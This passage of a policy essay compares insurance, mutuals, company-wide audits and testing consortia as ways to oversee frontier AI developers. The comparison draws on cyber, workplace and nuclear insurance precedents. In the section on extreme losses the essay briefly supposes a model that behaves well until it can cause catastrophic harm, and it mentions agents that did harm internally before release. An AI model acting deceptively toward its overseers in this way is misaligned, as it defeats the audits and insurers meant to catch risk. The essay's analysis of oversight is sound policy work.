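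Weil and Trout disagree about which losses insurers handle best. Weil expects insurers to price policies most accurately for harms that are reasonably likely. Trout thinks insurance does less for safety with these harms, because lawsuits and customers already give companies a reason to prevent small accidents and faulty products. By Trout's argument, AIUC's policies for AI agents, which cover up to $50 million, are among the less promising uses of insurance as a regulator.

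The two proposals may disagree less about catastrophes than they seem to. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide, and the 2024 CrowdStrike software failure cost tens of billions, according to Trout. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe includes losses of that size, but a large insurance pool could at least pay a substantial part of them.

The weakness of a mutual, however, is that the developers would own the body that inspects them. Trout replies that no single member would control the board, and that each would have to help pay for the others' accidents, which gives every member a reason to want strict inspections of its rivals. But all of them would gain from weaker rules for everybody, and with only a handful of members they could easily agree on them. Car insurers, which own the IIHS, don't have this conflict because they don't sell cars.

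### The sceptics and cyber insurance

Sceptics argue that insurers often fail to prevent losses even though they pay for them. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made this case about insurance in general in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout cites them for examples of insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another and did little about moral hazard. Some encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

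The last of these problems comes from the nature of liability insurance. The insurer pays only when somebody brings a successful claim, so it can save money by preventing accidents or by defeating claims. Suppose a company's accidents cause $100 million of harm a year, and victims recover half of it from the insurer. The insurer can spend $1 million in one of two ways:

| Use of the $1 million | Harm to victims | Insurer pays | Insurer saves, before the cost |
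|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100 million | $50 million | – |
| Safety work that prevents a tenth of accidents | $90 million | $45 million | $5 million |
| Lawyers who cut victims' recovery from 50% to 40% | $100 million | $40 million | $10 million |

The lawyers are the better investment for the insurer, although they prevent no harm at all.

Similarly, after an attack, cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written report might become evidence of negligence. This reduced the risk of losing a lawsuit, but also made it harder for the customer to learn how the attacker got in. Trout describes this practice and accepts that only legislation can really fix it.

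Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied the sceptical case to AI in 2025. They concluded from cyber insurers' lax record that liability insurers probably won't price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to reduce the risk. AI shares several features that made cyber risk difficult to insure, including rapid change and customers who know far more than the insurer.

Compulsory insurance could even strengthen some of their objections. If every developer had to buy a policy, some would look for the cheapest one that satisfied the law, and an insurer that sent inspectors would charge more than one that sent a questionnaire.

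Trout points to more recent progress by cyber insurers, which now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire and have agreed to require protections such as a second login step. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, also credits insurers with making that step a standard precaution.

Trout also notes that cyber insurance has become profitable, which suggests that insurers can set adequate prices overall. Profitability is weaker evidence that insurance makes companies safer, because an insurer can make a profit by charging every large company more, careful or not. Trout argues that such crude prices would still help, since a developer would pay more if it did a larger amount of risky work. These prices would discourage dangerous activity but would not reward a company for doing the same activity more safely.

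The record of workplace insurance is more encouraging. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for injuries at work regardless of fault, so insurers had less to gain from arguing about negligence. Their inspectors and engineers turned to preventing accidents, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. Machines and working practices were changing for other reasons too, so insurers weren't responsible for the whole decline. Trout wants a similar no-fault rule for AI catastrophes.

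Trout and the sceptics both expect an ordinary, unregulated insurance market to do little for AI safety. They disagree about whether legislators can design a better one. More actual markets support the sceptics' view, while Trout relies mainly on the example of nuclear power.

### The nuclear precedent and losses nobody can pay

American nuclear plants have the two kinds of insurer that Trout proposes for AI. American Nuclear Insurers is a pool that several insurance companies support, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual. Insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and help run programmes that accredit operators. Serious safety incidents have fallen by more than 90%, according to Trout.

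Insurers also seem to have judged the risk well. In the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while the latest government report estimated one in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies one incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years.

Nuclear insurance is good evidence that insurers can price a rare danger with few past losses, but weaker evidence that they can regulate an industry alone, because nuclear operators also answer to a government regulator. Reactors change slowly too. An inspector who returns after a year will find much the same plant, while an AI developer may have replaced its main model several times.

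No insurer could pay for the worst imaginable AI disasters. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A loss on that scale would bankrupt an insurer, leaving it as judgment-proof as the developer, so the possibility would hardly affect the premium. Weil accepts this and would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and take responsibility for false ones. He also wants the government to monitor the risks that the premium doesn't reflect.

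He suggests copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 for losses slightly too large for ordinary insurance. The Act can require the operators of every licensed nuclear reactor to pay after an accident at any one of them. If six AI developers each had to contribute up to $10 billion after an accident at any one of them, victims could recover up to $65 billion, including $5 billion from ordinary insurance. Each developer would also have a strong reason to care about its rivals' precautions.

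Even that sum is only about 0.4% of $16 trillion. The developers might also be unable to pay, because a disaster large enough to trigger the scheme could destroy confidence in every AI company at once.

The government could cover part of the remaining loss, as it does for terrorism. Insurers paid $32.5 billion after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then cut terrorism cover so sharply that major building projects stalled, according to Trout. A federal programme now shares large terrorism losses, up to $100 billion a year. A similar programme for AI would help victims, but companies that expect the government to pay may take less care, a problem economists call charity hazard.

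Weil's most original suggestion is that a court could order a developer to pay punitive damages after a near miss, in proportion to the catastrophe it had risked. The developer would still exist and could pay, unlike after the catastrophe itself. It would be difficult to decide how close the disaster had come and how bad it would have been.

Weil argues that the precautions against ordinary and extreme losses are largely the same. Better protection against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents would help with both. This is right for many accidents, but perhaps not for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to cause an extreme loss. It would cause few ordinary losses before then, so an insurer that looked mainly at ordinary losses might set a low premium for it.

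### Audits of the whole company

Both proposals need people who can judge whether a developer is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how they might do this. Its authors include Weil, Trout and Ball, as well as staff of Fathom, METR and UL Solutions, a testing company in the UL family. Not all of them endorse every claim in the paper.

The auditors would examine the company as well as its models. They would look at its internal use of AI, its computer security and how its managers make safety decisions. A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so a test of the released product would come too late.

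Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

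An audit's conclusion would state the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when they no longer held. The IIHS could have used such a rule for driver-assistance systems, whose software can change after the test. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. A new nonprofit with government backing would audit the auditors. The researchers also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, so they recognise the problem Weil describes but have not settled on a solution.

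Independent verifiers would still face a technical problem. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), AI tests that reliably measure what the testers want to know remain notoriously hard to build. An honest verifier with a poor test may therefore do little better than a lenient one.

### A consortium modelled on the IIHS

*The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) proposed something closer to the IIHS. The consortium would continually develop tests of AI models and publish results that ordinary people could understand, but it would not certify anyone. Frazier hoped that better information would influence customers and help legislators write better rules.

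He draws three lessons from the IIHS: it keeps changing its tests, it employs leading experts, and it has earned enough public trust to challenge carmakers. For example, when carmakers advertised their 1972 models as safer than earlier ones, the institute tested them and found that they cost more to repair after the same crashes. This did not really refute the safety claim, because repair costs don't measure injuries, but it showed buyers that somebody was checking what carmakers said.

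The consortium would struggle to hire people, because AI companies pay high salaries and have the best equipment. Frazier suggests three ways to fund it:

- **Insurers** could pay, as they do for the IIHS, if a large enough market for AI insurance develops.
- **The largest AI developers** could set up a trust, as Meta did for the board that reviews its decisions about online content.
- **The Federal Reserve** could provide the money, as it does for the federal consumer finance agency, so that the consortium would not depend on Congress every year.

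Only the first option would create an insurer-funded testing body, but it looks difficult for now because few companies sell explicit AI cover and many larger insurers are excluding AI from their policies. A trust would be quicker to set up, but the developers would decide how much to put into it. If they could also decide whether to add more later, the consortium would have a reason not to offend them.

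Compulsory insurance could help solve the funding problem. If every frontier developer had to buy cover, a small statutory levy on each premium could fund the consortium. A 2% levy on $500 million of annual premiums would raise $10 million a year. Developers would bear much of the cost, but none could withhold its share after a bad result, and testers would not have to compete for their business.

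### How today's evaluators get paid and get in

Two of the best-known evaluators use neither model. METR relies mainly on donations, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government. Neither depends on developers' fees, so they avoid the conflict of interest that worries Weil. But they also don't have to cover losses caused by their mistakes, so they risk mainly their reputations.

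The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator? | Where does the money come from? | What does a bad assessment cost the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer | Possibly its licence |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, from willing insurers | The developer's premiums | Claims, up to the policy limit |
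| Mutual | The developers together | All members' premiums | Claims, which the members share |
| Consortium | Nobody, as it chooses what to test | Insurers, a trust or the Federal Reserve | Reputation |
| METR | METR and the developer agree | Mainly donors | Reputation |
| UK AISI | The government and the developer agree | Taxpayers | Reputation |

For METR and AISI, access is a bigger problem than money. Most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers that give outsiders more access usually do so through a special contract whose terms are rarely public, and they can strongly influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the evaluator publishes.

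AISI could test an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 because Anthropic supplied it. An evaluator in that position may worry that the company will withhold its next model after harsh criticism, even if the evaluator takes no money from the company. The IIHS doesn't have this worry because it can buy almost any car from a dealer.

The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a legal right to the records, staff and systems they need, and a developer that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day. The firms doing the separate annual audits would have a similar right without an IVO licence, but the developer would hire them too. METR might gain access as an auditor or as an IVO's subcontractor, but in either role it would have to accept rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. An insurer could demand similar access as a condition of cover, though a developer could look for another insurer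 that asked for less.

Weil's proposal and the FRONTIER Act could be combined, as he points out, by amending the bill to link verification to insurance. The insurer could choose and pay the IVO, and the law could guarantee the IVO's access. The developer would still pay through its premium, but it could no longer dismiss a strict verifier without also finding a new insurer.
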